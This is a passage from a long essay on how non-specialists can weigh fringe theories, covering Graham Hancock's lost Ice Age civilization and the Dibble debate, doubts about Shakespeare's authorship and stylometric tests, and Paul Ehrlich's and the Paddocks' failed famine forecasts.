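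Hancock answers the lack of remains with the maxim that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. But this holds only where a search would probably have missed the thing. In indy100's interview *How I took on Joe Rogan and Graham Hancock*, Dibble says that archaeologists have identified thousands of Ice Age sites, all with the slight traces of hunter-gatherers. Suppose that only one site in a thousand from that time belonged to the lost civilization, and that its towns were no easier to find than a hunter's campfire. The chance that 3,000 discovered sites would include none of them is 0.999^3,000, or about 5%. Towns are much easier to find than campfires, so the real chance should be smaller.

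Hancock can answer that the sample is unfair because the towns were all on coasts that are now underwater. Seeing what is wrong with this takes specialist knowledge. Dibble told Robinson that the ice sheets had pressed the land down, and that when they melted, some coasts rose as fast as the sea or faster. In parts of the north-western United States and Canada, the Ice Age shoreline is now on dry land, and archaeologists have explored it and found no civilization. The theory also requires survivors who taught farming. Archaeologists can tell domesticated plants from wild ones because domesticated plants have larger seeds and don't shed them as readily, but they have found no domesticated plants from the lost civilization.

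The match with Plato's date weakens in a similar way once a reader knows the text. At the start of the *Timaeus*, Socrates says he would like to see his ideal city at war, and Plato then supplies a war between Atlantis and an early Athens that stands for the ideal city. If Plato's date for Atlantis is history, his early Athens should be history too, but archaeologists who know the site of Athens find that it doesn't fit his description. Dibble also points out that Greek artists illustrated even myths for which no text survives. More than a hundred objects show Achilles and Ajax playing a board game, but no object shows Atlantis.

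### A map, a statue and a pyramid

Hapgood, von Däniken, Menzies and Hancock all used the same map as evidence, though they disagreed about who had made the original. The Ottoman sailor Piri Reis drew it in 1513 from about twenty older maps, including one by Columbus, and only a part survives. Near the bottom, the coast of South America turns sharply east. In *Maps of the Ancient Sea Kings* (1966), Hapgood argued that this stretch was the coast of Antarctica without its ice, which would mean that somebody had charted it before the ice covered it. An American air force officer had written to him that this part of the map agreed remarkably well with a survey of the land under the ice.

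The side-by-side coastlines and the officer's letter give little to object to unless the reader knows the evidence against them. Piri Reis wrote beside this coast that the country was said to be very hot and to have large snakes. His coast also continues unbroken from Brazil. To identify it as Antarctica, one must leave out hundreds of miles of South America and the open sea south of Cape Horn. Historians of maps have simpler explanations, such as that the mapmaker bent the coast to fit his parchment. The comparison with the survey also fails because ice weighs the land down, which probably only a geologist would think of. Without the ice, Antarctica would stand higher and have a different coastline from the one the surveyors found beneath it. East Antarctica has also been under ice for millions of years, since long before there were people to map it.

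The Sphinx is a harder case, because a qualified geologist supports an unorthodox date. Egyptologists date the statue to the reign of Khafre, around 2500 BC. In the early 1990s Robert Schoch of Boston University argued that heavy rain had cut the deep, rounded channels in the walls of the pit around it. He thought Egypt was already too dry for that by Khafre's time, so the first carving must date from 5000 BC or earlier. Hancock dates it to the end of the Ice Age.

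Weathering can date a wall only if we know how fast its rock wears away. Other geologists think the softer layers of this limestone crumble quickly, helped by salt in the stone. The archaeological evidence is better. Masons built the temple in front of the Sphinx with blocks cut from the pit, and researchers have matched the rock layers in those blocks to the layers in the pit. The temple belongs to Khafre's dynasty, so the pit does too, though readers can't see any of this in photographs of the channels.

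Hancock also argues that the builders of the Great Pyramid knew the size of the Earth. The pyramid's original height, about 146.6 metres, multiplied by 43,200 gives 6,333 kilometres, which is within 0.4% of the distance from the Earth's centre to the pole. The perimeter of the base multiplied by the same number is close to the Earth's circumference. The number 43,200 is 600 times 72, and the slow wobble of the Earth's axis shifts the stars by one degree every 72 years.

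Dibble correctly replied that the trick works just as well with 69 and 420. The exact multiplier would be about 43,361, and 628 times 69 is 43,332, which fits better than Hancock's 43,200. Every whole number up to about 320 has some multiple that fits at least as well as his. Hancock might object that 600 is a rounder multiplier than 628, but 500 times 87 also fits better than his figure. The match with the perimeter adds little evidence. The pyramid's perimeter is about 2π times its height, much as a circle's circumference is 2π times its radius, so if one measurement fits, the other nearly has to. A listener could check Hancock's claim with a pocket calculator, but would have to think of trying other numbers.

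### Gunung Padang

Hancock's theory came closest to scientific support with a paper about Gunung Padang, a set of stone terraces on an extinct volcano in West Java that he had featured in his 2022 Netflix series. In the paper, published in *Archaeological Prospection* on 20 October 2023, the Indonesian geologist Danny Hilman Natawidjaja and his colleagues described a pyramid beneath the terraces, and they thanked Hancock for proofreading the paper.

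The team had surveyed the hill between 2011 and 2014 with ground-penetrating methods and drilled a core. They identified four layers, the deepest of which was hardened lava that they said people had "meticulously sculpted". They radiocarbon-dated soil from between the stones. According to Scientific American's *Experts Doubt Claims that World's Oldest Pyramid Was Discovered in Indonesia*, they placed the first stage of building between 27,000 and 16,000 years ago. The oldest Egyptian pyramid is about 4,600 years old.

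A non-expert had good reason to be impressed by a peer-reviewed paper with radar images and laboratory dates. The dates were accurate, but radiocarbon in soil shows roughly when the plants in it died, and a natural hill contains old soil whether or not anybody builds on it. The dates could help show a pyramid's age only if people had put the stones there, which was the point in dispute. The archaeologist Bill Farley noted that the oldest samples had none of the usual signs of people, such as charcoal or bone fragments. Dibble thought that weathering and stones rolling downhill could account for the layers.

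Natawidjaja answered that the stones were too regular, too neatly arranged and too heavy for that, some weighing 300 kilograms. The Jerusalem Post describes a natural process, columnar jointing, that produces such stones. Lava shrinks as it cools and cracks into long, straight-sided pillars, like those of Devils Tower in Wyoming. Someone who has never seen this can easily mistake the pillars for masonry. People did build the visible terraces, though much later. Critics in Times Higher Education's *Paper claiming world's oldest pyramid retracted over error* say artefacts from the site suggest an age of about 2,000 years.

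The journal withdrew the paper in March 2024. According to the retraction notice, reprinted in Retraction Watch's *Controversial pyramid paper retracted* (2024), the major error was dating soil unconnected with any human activity, and the reviewers had missed it. Dibble suspected that none of them knew the region's archaeology, since the paper combined so many methods that few people could judge them all. Although the reviewers were experts, they may have been little better able than the public to judge this question.

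All the authors objected to the retraction, and Natawidjaja's team asked on Facebook whether it was "a severe form of censorship". A reader commenting at Retraction Watch agreed, arguing that the paper had shown the structure was man-made and so could use the soil to date it. That would be a stronger defence if the paper had shown this, but even then builders might have packed a wall with soil much older than the wall.

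News outlets have kept repeating the claim since the retraction. In July 2026, La República opened *Lo hallado bajo esta pirámide desconcierta a científicos* (2026) with the lava core, which it said defied decades of research, and explained further down that the journal had withdrawn the study. A month later, Sputnik Türkiye used the headline of *Tarih kitapları son bulgularla baştan yazılabilir* (2026) to say that history books might have to be rewritten and to ask who had built the 25,000-year-old pyramid.

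### The comet

Hancock's best scientific support is the Younger Dryas impact hypothesis. The Younger Dryas was a return to near-glacial cold that began about 12,900 years ago and lasted about 1,200 years. Most climate scientists attribute it to meltwater from the ice sheets, which weakened the Atlantic currents that carry heat north. In 2007 a team led by Richard Firestone proposed instead that a comet had broken up over North America. They pointed to tiny beads of melted material and other unusual particles in soils of about that age. Other researchers later found a spike of platinum in Greenland ice.

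This is an ordinary scientific dispute, although the hypothesis's supporters are losing it. Critics say that other laboratories could not reproduce some of the findings, that several of the soil layers are not the right age, and that nobody has found a crater from the impact. Supporters hoped that a crater discovered beneath the Greenland ice was the right one, but in 2022 geologists dated it to about 58 million years ago. Still, both sides publish in scientific journals and argue about measurements that others can check. Hancock is entitled to cite the roughly 100 scientists who he says have published on the impact since 2006.

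But even if a comet did strike, that would only explain how a civilization might have perished. It wouldn't be evidence that there had been one. A strike also cannot easily explain why the civilization left no remains, because the camps and stone tools of hunters from those same centuries have survived. A reader who checks whether the impact hypothesis is respectable will find papers by real scientists, and can easily mistake them for support for the whole theory.

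### Netflix and the archaeologists' letter

Hancock's eight-part series *Ancient Apocalypse* appeared on Netflix in November 2022 and stayed near the top of its charts for weeks. Hancock claims it has had tens of millions of viewers. The fact-checker Sam Doak describes him scanning ancient sites with radar, tracking the changing positions of stars and diving in the Bahamas. Hancock's books have been on bestseller lists for about thirty years. Not all viewers believe him, but Dibble says polls find that about half of Americans believe in some lost civilization of this kind.

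On 30 November the Society for American Archaeology (2022), which has more than 5,500 members, wrote an open letter to Netflix and the production company. Its president, Daniel Sandweiss, objected that Hancock attacked archaeologists, that the label "docuseries" implied a basis in fact, and that the theory had long been associated with white supremacists. He asked Netflix to add disclaimers and reclassify the series as science fiction. A spokesman for the society later told DW that the company had not replied (*'Ancient Apocalypse' Netflix series unfounded, experts say*).

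The society did not ask for the series to be withdrawn, so it demanded less than Macmillan's critics had in 1950. Sandweiss wrote that a century of research had found no such civilization, but he did not address the Sphinx, Plato or any other specific claim. This still gave Hancock an opening, and he replied to the letter nearly line by line, repeatedly asking which claims were false.

The charge of racism did not help an undecided viewer either. Sandweiss had historical grounds for it. Earlier versions of the theory credited white survivors with what Indigenous peoples had built, and in *Fingerprints of the Gods* Hancock retold myths of pale, bearded bringers of civilization, which Sandweiss says the Spanish conquerors had altered for their own benefit. Hancock replied that respected scholars of the time had also treated the myths as authentic, and that the series never mentions race. Whoever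 is right, a theory's origins and misuse don't settle whether it is true. A viewer who wanted to know whether there had been an Ice Age civilization could have concluded from the exchange that only Hancock was discussing evidence.

### Hancock against Dibble

Times Higher Education's *Archaeology v Graham Hancock* (2023) reported that archaeologists had long declined to debate Hancock because they feared lending him credibility. An earlier debate on Rogan's programme had given them reason to be wary. The professional sceptic Michael Shermer conceded in it that he knew "very little" about Hancock's claims on the age of the Sphinx, according to Jason Colavito's *Michael Shermer Debated Graham Hancock on the Joe Rogan Experience*. A general sceptic is also a non-expert, so he may be right to reject the theory and still be unable to respond when its author produces a photograph.

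The debate format usually works against the expert. JNS's *Joe Rogan and the death of expertise*, an opinion piece about another of Rogan's guests, points out that a conspiracy theory takes about five minutes to look up and repeat, and far longer to debunk. Hancock's claims range from Egyptology to ocean geology, so no single opponent is an expert on all of them. He also defends only a possibility, so he succeeds if the audience leaves thinking that nobody really knows, whereas the archaeologist has to show that the evidence supports one conclusion.

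In ZME Science's *Why I Talked to Pseudoarchaeologist Graham Hancock on Joe Rogan*, Dibble predicted that some colleagues would call him a pawn of pseudoscientists. He went on the show anyway because scholars mostly talk to one another, while Rogan has an audience of tens of millions. The episode, released on 16 April 2024, lasted about four and a half hours. Within roughly a month it had more than 5 million views on YouTube alone, according to Daily Grail's *The Great Lost Civilization Debate*.

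Dibble explained what archaeologists have found from the Ice Age and how they find it, with slides on seeds, coasts and ice cores, rather than disputing Hancock's claims site by site. He then asked what evidence there was for the civilization. By Dibble's timing, Hancock admitted at one hour and 27 minutes that there is at present "no evidence for an advanced civilisation". After that, Hancock's case rested on the parts of the Sahara and the sea floor that nobody has searched. Dibble told indy100 that he thought he had won, and that Rogan had seemed to agree with much of what he said. PJ Media's *Joe Rogan BLASTED as Anti-Free Speech and Pro-Cancel Culture* (2024), a conservative opinion piece with no obvious loyalty to university experts, said that Hancock had been "destroyed". Colavito (2024), a long-standing critic of Hancock, found little drama in the debate.

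Huber's 1974 case against Velikovsky rested on evidence that the audience couldn't judge. Dibble also had specialist knowledge, but any listener could follow his main question. He had hours to build up to it, and his opponent was willing to answer. If any of these had been missing, the result might well have been different. Shermer had as much time as Dibble, but he didn't know the material.

Dibble's win did not last on Rogan's own programme. Hancock accused Dibble of lying and set out his complaints in a video, *Fact-checking science communicator Flint Dibble on Joe Rogan Experience episode 2136*. By November 2024 PJ Media was quoting Rogan as saying that Dibble had "played fast and loose with the truth". Even if all of Hancock's complaints were sound, they would weaken Dibble's case against the civilization without supporting the case for it. But a listener who had trusted Dibble on seeds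 and ice cores could not check the complaints, and was now hearing from a host he liked that Dibble was dishonest. Nobody seems to have surveyed the audience before and after the debate, so the evidence about changed minds consists of comments, view counts and statements from people who had already formed an opinion.

Dibble has continued to teach the public. In Barras's *New Scientist* interview, *It's stripping Indigenous people of their heritage* (2024), he argues for "pre-bunking", or warning people about misleading claims before they meet them. Hancock still has the larger audience. In June 2026, Múlt-kor's *Intő példa az ősi civilizációk pusztulása a modern emberiség számára* (2026) reported a new podcast interview in which he again described the cataclysm of 12,800 years ago, this time as a warning to a modern society with the technology to destroy itself.

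## Doubts that Shakespeare wrote the plays

The theory that William Shakespeare of Stratford-upon-Avon did not write the plays published under his name has had supporters as able as those of any fringe theory, including Mark Twain, Sigmund Freud and several justices of the US Supreme Court. It depends on old documents and on the style of the works. Physical evidence, such as the ice cores, seeds and layers of soil that critics could cite against Velikovsky and Hancock, can't settle who wrote *Hamlet*.

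### From Delia Bacon to the Earl of Oxford

Shakespeare was a glover's son who became an actor and a shareholder in a London theatre company. He died in 1616, and his colleagues published his collected plays in 1623 in a volume now called the First Folio. For more than two centuries nobody seems to have seriously disputed that he wrote them. By the 1850s admirers were calling him the greatest writer who ever lived, and some readers could not reconcile that reputation with records of a man who dealt in land and malt and went to court over debts.

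In 1857 the American writer Delia Bacon argued in *The Philosophy of the Plays of Shakspere Unfolded* that a group of reformers, including Francis Bacon (no relation) and Walter Raleigh, had written the plays. Mark Twain also doubted Shakespeare's authorship in *Is Shakespeare Dead?* (1909), where he compared Shakespeare's biography to a museum brontosaur made of nine bones and a great deal of plaster.

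In 1920 an English schoolteacher, J. Thomas Looney, proposed that Edward de Vere, seventeenth Earl of Oxford (1550–1604), wrote the plays. Oxford soon became the favourite candidate. His supporters call themselves Oxfordians and their opponents Stratfordians. Freud wrote to Looney that the Stratford man seemed to have nothing to justify his claim, "whereas Oxford has almost everything". Elliott and Valenza, a political scientist and a mathematician at Claremont McKenna College, quote the letter in *Oxford by the Numbers* (2004). Ward Elliott's father, a Harvard professor, also doubted that Shakespeare wrote the plays.

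### The case for doubt

Whoever wrote the plays seems to have known law, falconry, heraldry, several languages, Italy and the manners of courtiers. No record shows that Shakespeare attended school. His only certain handwriting is six awkward signatures, and his will leaves his wife the second-best bed but mentions no books or manuscripts. Mark Anderson, an Oxfordian author, said in Smithsonian Magazine's *To Be or Not to Be Shakespeare* that "the greatest manhunt in literary history" had found no manuscripts and no letters. The public also seems not to have noticed when he died.

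Oxford looks much more like the man readers imagine. He grew up in the house of Lord Burghley, Queen Elizabeth's chief adviser, spent time in Italy, published poems and married Burghley's daughter. Hamlet courts the daughter of Polonius, a royal adviser who closely resembles Burghley. The speaker of the sonnets is ageing and lame. Scholars used to date the sonnets to the 1590s, when Oxford was lame and in his forties and Shakespeare had just turned thirty.

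Elliott and Valenza concede that on this selection of evidence Oxford seems the likelier author, but they point out that supporters of Francis Bacon and Christopher Marlowe have drawn up equally long lists of resemblances for their own candidates. The students who worked with them started from a list of fifty-eight full or partial candidates. As with the explanations of Noah's Flood that Alexander read, at most one of these theories could be right. The life of a well-documented nobleman contains hundreds of facts to compare with thirty-odd plays, so a patient supporter will always find matches. A reader who knows only the Oxfordian list won't realize how easily supporters of other candidates made lists just as long.

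### What the documents say about the two men

Ben Jonson, a rival playwright who must have known Shakespeare well, wrote in the First Folio that Shakespeare had "small Latin and less Greek". John Heminges and Henry Condell, the actors who presented the volume, called the author their fellow, and Shakespeare's will names them both. Alan Nelson, the Earl of Oxford's biographer, argues that nobody would have called an earl a "fellow" of actors and that Jonson wouldn't have accused one of poor Latin; Elliott and Valenza reprint his remarks. In 1598 Francis Meres praised both Oxford and Shakespeare as writers of comedy, evidently as two people.

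The silence after Shakespeare's death was less complete than the doubters suggest. Nelson notes that the First Folio mentions a eulogy by the poet William Basse, so Basse must have written it by 1623. The silence is also weak evidence for Oxford. If Oxford's authorship was a secret, people in 1616 believed the great playwright had just died, and they had as much reason to mourn him as if they were right. The lack of tributes would support Oxford's case only if the public knew the truth, and then it is odd that nobody wrote it down.

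Specialists have also cast doubt on several premises of the case. Nelson found that Oxford's formal education ended without distinction when he was thirteen and that his university degrees were ceremonial. Scholars now date most of the sonnets to the seventeenth century, when Shakespeare was about forty. The linguist David Crystal and, separately, Elliott and Valenza found that admirers had greatly exaggerated how large Shakespeare's vocabulary was compared with other writers'.

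Oxford died in 1604, and scholars date several of the plays to after his death. They also think Shakespeare wrote *Henry VIII* and *The Two Noble Kinsmen* with John Fletcher, who was twenty-four when Oxford died. Oxfordians can reply that the earl left drafts for others to finish, and that scholars built the accepted dates around Shakespeare's life. The second reply resembles Meynell's defence of Velikovsky, and the best answer to it is again evidence that does not rely on the disputed dates.

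### Counting an author's habits

Stylometry is the statistical comparison of writing habits, such as how often an author uses hyphens or relative clauses. A test from the 1940s showed the need for it. The Oxfordian Louis Bénézet used to give English professors seventy lines that mixed Shakespeare with Oxford and ask them to tell the two apart. They had great trouble, and he concluded that the styles were nearly identical. In 1980 Steven May, the editor of Oxford's poems, showed that some of the "Oxford" lines were by Robert Greene.

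From 1987 to 1994 Elliott and Valenza's students built a computer archive of Elizabethan verse and drama, and the two professors developed the tests. The tests look for differences, because a match proves little. Elliott and Valenza compare this to Cinderella's slipper, which might fit another woman but almost certainly rules out anyone who takes a size ten.

They tested Oxford on the 3,042 words of verse that May accepts as his. They divided Shakespeare's undisputed poems into fourteen blocks of about the same length and noted the lowest and highest score on each habit. One measure is grade level, an estimate of the school year a reader would need to have reached, based partly on sentence length. Shakespeare's blocks range from grade 10 to grade 14, while Oxford's poems score at grade 7. Lines that end on an extra unstressed syllable make up 5% to 23% of each Shakespeare block, but none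 of Oxford's verse.

They then combined the results. Genuine Shakespeare fails a given test, meaning it falls outside his own range, about 2.6% of the time, so the chance of at least one failure in fourteen tests is 1 − 0.974¹⁴, or about 0.308. The most unusual block of Shakespeare's poems has one failure, while Oxford has six on the same tests. The chance of exactly six is 3,003 × 0.026⁶ × 0.974⁸, where 3,003 is the number of ways to choose six tests from fourteen. Adding the chances of seven or more brings the total to about 0.000000775. Dividing 0.308 by that number gives roughly 400,000, so Oxford's poems are about 400,000 times less likely than Shakespeare's own oddest block to have come from Shakespeare by chance.

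That figure holds only if failing one test doesn't make failing another more likely. Four of the fourteen tests measure features of the verse line, which depend on metre, and Oxford fails three of them. Without those four, he fails three of ten, and the same arithmetic lowers the ratio to about 126. Adding a hand count of relative clauses, which Oxford also fails, raises it to about 1,900. Elliott and Valenza tried to allow for metre by comparing only lines in iambic pentameter, but Oxford left just 1,304 words of those, and their methods work much less well on short samples. The results still count heavily against him, but less than that first figure suggests.

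The method works well on whole plays. Each of the twenty-nine plays they treat as purely Shakespeare's fails at most two of forty-eight tests, while each of fifty-one plays by other writers fails at least ten. Shakespeare's ranges came from the same twenty-nine plays, which inflates the first result but not the second. An outside re-analysis, *Signifying Nothing*, found the study's errors few and insignificant. It also concluded that something was wrong with either methods of this kind or scholars' beliefs about what Shakespeare wrote. One puzzle is that even the parts of co-authored plays that scholars assign to Shakespeare tend to fail.

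In *Auditing the Stylometricians*, John Shahan and Richard Whalen dispute the whole claim that stylometry has ruled Oxford out. Some Oxfordians instead accept that the styles differ and say that the earl's changed as he matured. The dates of the plays are a problem for this explanation. Some of Shakespeare's habits, including the unstressed line endings, changed steadily through his career, and on the usual dates they kept changing after Oxford died. If Oxfordians move the plays a decade or more earlier, Shakespeare's early work falls closer to Oxford's own poems, and the earl would have had to change at least seven habits abruptly at the age of forty-three.

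### What Shakespeare professors think

In 2007 the *New York Times* surveyed 265 randomly selected professors who taught Shakespeare at American four-year colleges. The Playgoer's *Niederkorn...He's Baaaaaack* (2007), a theatre blogger's complaint that the paper was indulging the doubters, reports that 82% saw no good reason to question Shakespeare's authorship. A professor who took part gave the other figures in The Freudian Petticoat's *The Shakespeare Authorship Question* (2007): 6% saw good reason and 11% said there possibly was. (She put the number of respondents at 295.)

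Shakespeare by Another Name's *The 17 percent solution* (2007), an Oxfordian blog post, added the last two groups together and presented the total as encouraging. But a professor who thinks there is possibly a good reason to question Shakespeare's authorship hasn't said that someone else wrote the plays, let alone that Oxford did. With 265 replies, the 82% is accurate to within about five points if the professors who replied were typical of those the paper approached.

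Experts clearly agree that Shakespeare wrote the plays, but for a long time they did little to explain why. In the Los Angeles Times (1993), a group of scholars wrote that they ignored the question for the same reason astrophysicists don't chase flying saucers. Elliott and Valenza say that amateurs did most of the work on both sides until Nelson and May joined in. A curious reader would therefore have found Charlton Ogburn's thick Oxfordian book, *The Mysterious William Shakespeare* (1984), long before a professor's answer to it.

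### Three justices hear the case

Lawyers have been especially fond of the subject. In 1916 a Chicago judge found for Francis Bacon in a real lawsuit and then set his own verdict aside, according to newspaper headlines listed in the legal magazine The Advocate. The best-known hearing was a mock appeal that American University sponsored in Washington on 25 September 1987, before about a thousand people. Two law professors argued the case, Peter Jaszi for Oxford and James Boyle for Shakespeare, and Supreme Court Justices William Brennan, Harry Blackmun and John Paul Stevens presided. Frontline's *Three Recent Debates/Mock Trials on the Shakespeare Authorship Question* summarises the arguments.

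An appeal court normally reviews a lower court's findings, but here there were none, so Brennan set the rules himself without consulting the other two judges. Because tradition favoured Shakespeare, Jaszi had to prove that Oxford wrote the plays, not just raise doubts about Shakespeare. Brennan also asked for "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than the usual civil one of more likely than not.

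All three justices found for Shakespeare, but their opinions, printed in PBS's *Moot Court Debate at American University*, differ a good deal. Brennan thought the doubters overrated the learning in the plays, which mistakenly give Bohemia a seacoast and have Cleopatra play billiards. He also thought the local grammar school could have taught Shakespeare what he needed. His decisive objection was that several important plays surfaced after Oxford died in 1604, and nobody had shown that Oxford wrote them before then. If even one was written later, Brennan said, the case for Oxford failed.

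Blackmun agreed that this was the legal answer but was less sure that it was the correct one. He thought the Oxfordians had come closer to proving their case than the supporters of any other candidate, and he would have preferred to leave the question to historians. He also told the audience that a clergyman named James Wilmot had proposed Francis Bacon as the author two hundred years earlier. This claim made the doubts seem old and respectable, but it was wrong. According to The New York Review of Books, the scholar James Shapiro has since disproved the belief that the movement is older than Delia Bacon.

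Stevens accepted that Jonson, Heminges and Condell made a solid case for Shakespeare if they were honest, but he was uneasy about how little people had written about Shakespeare in his lifetime and at his death. He said that from the plays alone he would have guessed the author was a nobleman, and that if Shakespeare didn't write them, Oxford very probably did. He also complained that the Oxfordians had no single coherent theory, and suggested one himself, that the Queen might have ordered the author to use a false name.

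In Boston in 1993, a federal judge presided over a similar mock trial, with expert witnesses and a jury of fourteen that included headmasters, librarians, lawyers and a psychiatrist. The jury voted ten to four for Shakespeare. The 29% who voted against him is a much larger share than the 6% of professors who saw good reason for doubt, but a jury that small is weak evidence, and its members had to choose a side.

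### What the justices came to believe

Stevens returned to the subject in a 1991 lecture, published as *The Shakespeare Canon of Statutory Construction* in the *University of Pennsylvania Law Review* (Stevens 1992). Lawyers call their rules for interpreting statutes "canons", and he applied five of them to Shakespeare. The first is to read the text, and the First Folio plainly names Shakespeare. The second is to read the whole text, which led him to the many passages that treat nobility as the highest standard of excellence. The third is to consider the context, and here he set Oxford's education against Jonson's remark about Shakespeare's Latin.

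The fourth canon allows a judge to consult a law's history. Stevens applied it by citing the Sherlock Holmes story in which a dog's failure to bark is a clue, and he argued that evidence of Shakespeare was similarly missing where one would expect it. Nobody has found a trace of Shakespeare's library, his son-in-law's medical journals never mention him, and seven years passed without public comment on his death. The fifth canon is common sense, and Stevens noted that both sides claim it. He supported his idea of a royal command with the Queen's 1586 grant to Oxford of £1,000 a year, which Oxford did not have to account for.

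The article gives both sides without reaching a verdict, but Stevens took much of his information from Ogburn. He wrote that Shakespeare's father and both daughters were apparently illiterate, although Brennan had said in 1987 that this was untrue of the father and the elder daughter, Susanna. He treated Oxford's degrees as real qualifications. He took the likeness between Polonius and Burghley from the historian A. L. Rowse, but Rowse's explanation of it does not depend on Oxford being the author. The footnote in Wilkes University's *The Max Rosenn Lecture Series in Law and Humanities* (1991) quotes Rowse as saying that Burghley had been guardian to the Earl of Southampton, and that the faction around the Earl of Essex detested Burghley. Shakespeare had dedicated two long poems to Southampton.

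Stevens later told the *Wall Street Journal* that the evidence against Shakespeare was "beyond a reasonable doubt" and asked, "Where are the books?", according to ABA Journal's *Justice Stevens, a Shakespeare Buff, Says Real Author Was Nobleman*. *The Oxfordian Era on the Supreme Court* (Wildenthal, 2016), an article on an Oxfordian society's website, lists five justices who openly questioned Shakespeare's authorship. It counts three as declared Oxfordians, namely Stevens, Blackmun and Antonin Scalia, who had not sat in 1987. Brennan is not among the three. He had prepared for the hearing with help from a Shakespeare scholar, who recalled in the Princeton Alumni Weekly that she had served as his "clerk".

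### Why legal habits can mislead

These were able people whose profession was weighing evidence, so the habits of that profession may be part of the explanation. One habit is to ask who bears the burden of proof, and that side tends to lose when few documents survive. In 1987 the burden lay with Oxford's side, which lost. Someone who later asks instead whether Shakespeare's authorship is proven, and wants letters and manuscripts as proof, may decide against Shakespeare without learning anything new. A historian asks which account best explains all the surviving documents, without assigning the burden of proof to either side.

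Courts also draw conclusions from missing records. If a company can't produce a contract, a judge may reasonably be suspicious, because companies keep contracts. Judging whether a playwright's letters ought to have lasted four centuries requires knowledge of the archives. If letters survive from one in ten playwrights of the period, Shakespeare's would probably be missing even if he wrote every line, and their absence should raise the odds against him by a factor of at most 1/0.9, or about 11%. If letters survive from nine in ten, the factor could be as high as ten. Jaszi told the court that many other Elizabethan playwrights had left a great deal, but someone who hasn't worked in the archives can't tell how strong that comparison is.

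A trial also gives two parties equal time, and judges learn to treat both with respect. Stevens praised the Oxfordians for honest views based on careful study, and he may well have been right. But equal time makes a theory that nearly all specialists reject look like one side of an open question, and it leaves out the dozens of rival candidates whose supporters were just as careful. A judge also has to work from what the two sides present, and Brennan said the lack of a record left the three judges "a little bit at sea".

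Judges spend much of their time inferring what an author meant from a text, and Stevens tried to infer from the plays who their author was. The talk of nobility in the plays is weak evidence of a noble author, because Shakespeare took many of his plots from histories of kings, such as Holinshed's *Chronicles*.

Still, the courtroom procedure worked better than the judges' later reading. Boyle could answer each point as Jaszi made it, and all three justices reached the verdict the specialists would have given. Stevens's doubts grew mostly afterwards, when he read Ogburn's book with no opposing lawyer to answer it.

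## Scientists' forecasts of catastrophe that failed

Velikovsky, Hancock and Looney were outsiders in the fields they wrote about, so a reader who sided with the specialists would have avoided their mistakes. That approach helps less with several famous forecasts of disaster from the late twentieth century. The forecasters had scientific training, other scientists sometimes agreed with them, and the disasters did not happen. Sceptics about AI risk often cite these failures, especially Paul Ehrlich's prediction of mass starvation.

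### Famine 1975!

In the 1960s many scientists feared that poor countries would soon run out of food. The brothers William and Paul Paddock, an agronomist and a retired State Department official, gave a date in the title of their bestseller *Famine 1975!* (1967). Death rates in poor countries were falling, birth rates were still high, and nearly half the people were under fifteen, so a large generation of future parents was already alive. Harvests were almost static. The Paddocks accepted that farmers could grow much more food and that couples could have fewer children, as the Japanese had done, but they saw no prospect of either happening in time, according to the World Socialist Movement's *Threat of Famine*, a 1968 review.

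That left imported grain, but the Paddocks calculated that from 1975 the United States would not have enough to spare, and they assumed that Canada, Australia and Argentina would send little. They therefore proposed triage, in which army doctors pass over the wounded who will die anyway and treat those they can save. According to The PorPor Books Blog, they listed Egypt, India and Haiti as countries that "can't be saved".

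William Paddock was writing about his own field. The brothers also knew that the American plant breeder Norman Borlaug had developed much higher-yielding wheat, but they judged that it would not be enough to save India. That depended on how fast millions of farmers would adopt the new seed, which nobody knew in 1967.

For a while the forecast seemed to be coming true. Harvests were poor in several regions between 1972 and 1974, and famine struck Ethiopia, the Sahel and Bangladesh. The New York Review of Books reported that the Ford administration was considering limits on grain exports. Berg (1975) was still responding to arguments for triage in *Fear of Trying*, a draft written at the World Bank. Then the shortage passed. American grain exports grew through the rest of the decade, and India never had the famine that was predicted to put it beyond help.

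### The Population Bomb

Ehrlich was a Stanford biologist already known for his work on how butterflies and plants evolve together. He wrote *The Population Bomb* with his wife Anne after a visit to Delhi. Breakthrough Journal's *Paul Ehrlich Was Wrong About India* reports worldwide sales of almost three million copies, and Ehrlich appeared on *The Tonight Show* more than twenty times.

The argument in *The Population Bomb* (Ehrlich, 1968) starts with compound growth. A population that grows by 2% a year doubles in 35 years, and the world's population was growing at about that rate. Ehrlich calculated that after about 900 years at that rate there would be sixty million billion people, or about a hundred for every square yard of the Earth's surface, including the oceans. Growth must therefore stop, and it can stop only if the birth rate falls or the death rate rises. This reasoning is correct,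 and readers can check the arithmetic by hand.

He then used farm statistics to argue that the crisis would come within about nine years, not 900. Food production in the poor countries had kept up with population until about 1958, he wrote, when "the stork passed the plow". In 1966 the world gained 70 million people and no extra food, so food per person fell 2%. Only ten countries grew more food than they consumed, and the United States shipped a quarter of its wheat crop to India. He attributed the 1967 recovery mostly to good weather, and he thought the new varieties of wheat and rice could delay the crisis by "only a decade or two" at best.

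This part is much weaker. Two bad harvests are poor evidence of a trend, and only someone who knew about plant breeding and Indian farming could judge what the new seeds would do. But a reader who had checked the arithmetic and found it sound would be inclined to trust the agronomy too.

Ehrlich's dates for the famines varied slightly. *American Scientist Sees Millions Dying of Hunger*, a Reuters report in the Montreal Gazette in December 1967, said he expected hundreds of millions of people to starve between 1970 and 1985. The first edition of his book put the famines in the 1970s, and the revised edition of 1971 put them in "the 1970s and 1980s". He wrote that at least ten million people would starve in each year of the 1970s, and that nothing could now prevent "a substantial increase in the world death rate". The Free Press article *Paul Ehrlich Was Wrong—but He Still Changed the World*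 quotes a much higher forecast he made elsewhere, of 100 to 200 million deaths from starvation a year. About 42 million people died from all causes in 1968 (3.5 billion people at 12 deaths per thousand), so even 100 million more deaths a year would have more than tripled the total.

Critics have collected many other failed predictions, but not all of their lists are fair. RealClearMarkets' *Paul Ehrlich Wasn't Premature* (2026) includes a claim that American life expectancy would drop to 42 by 1980. That number comes from a 1969 magazine essay that Ehrlich wrote as an imaginary history of the coming decade, so it is more a scenario than a prediction. His famine forecast, however, was an unhedged prediction.

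### How many experts agreed

Other scientists agreed with Ehrlich about the general danger. Kovarik (2026) writes in *Remembering Paul Ehrlich* that the physicist and novelist C. P. Snow and the oceanographer Roger Revelle had also warned that population might outgrow food. Borlaug himself, accepting the Nobel Peace Prize in 1970, agreed that better crops were a temporary reprieve and that population growth had to slow. In 1972 a United Nations conference in Stockholm put population growth among its top concerns.

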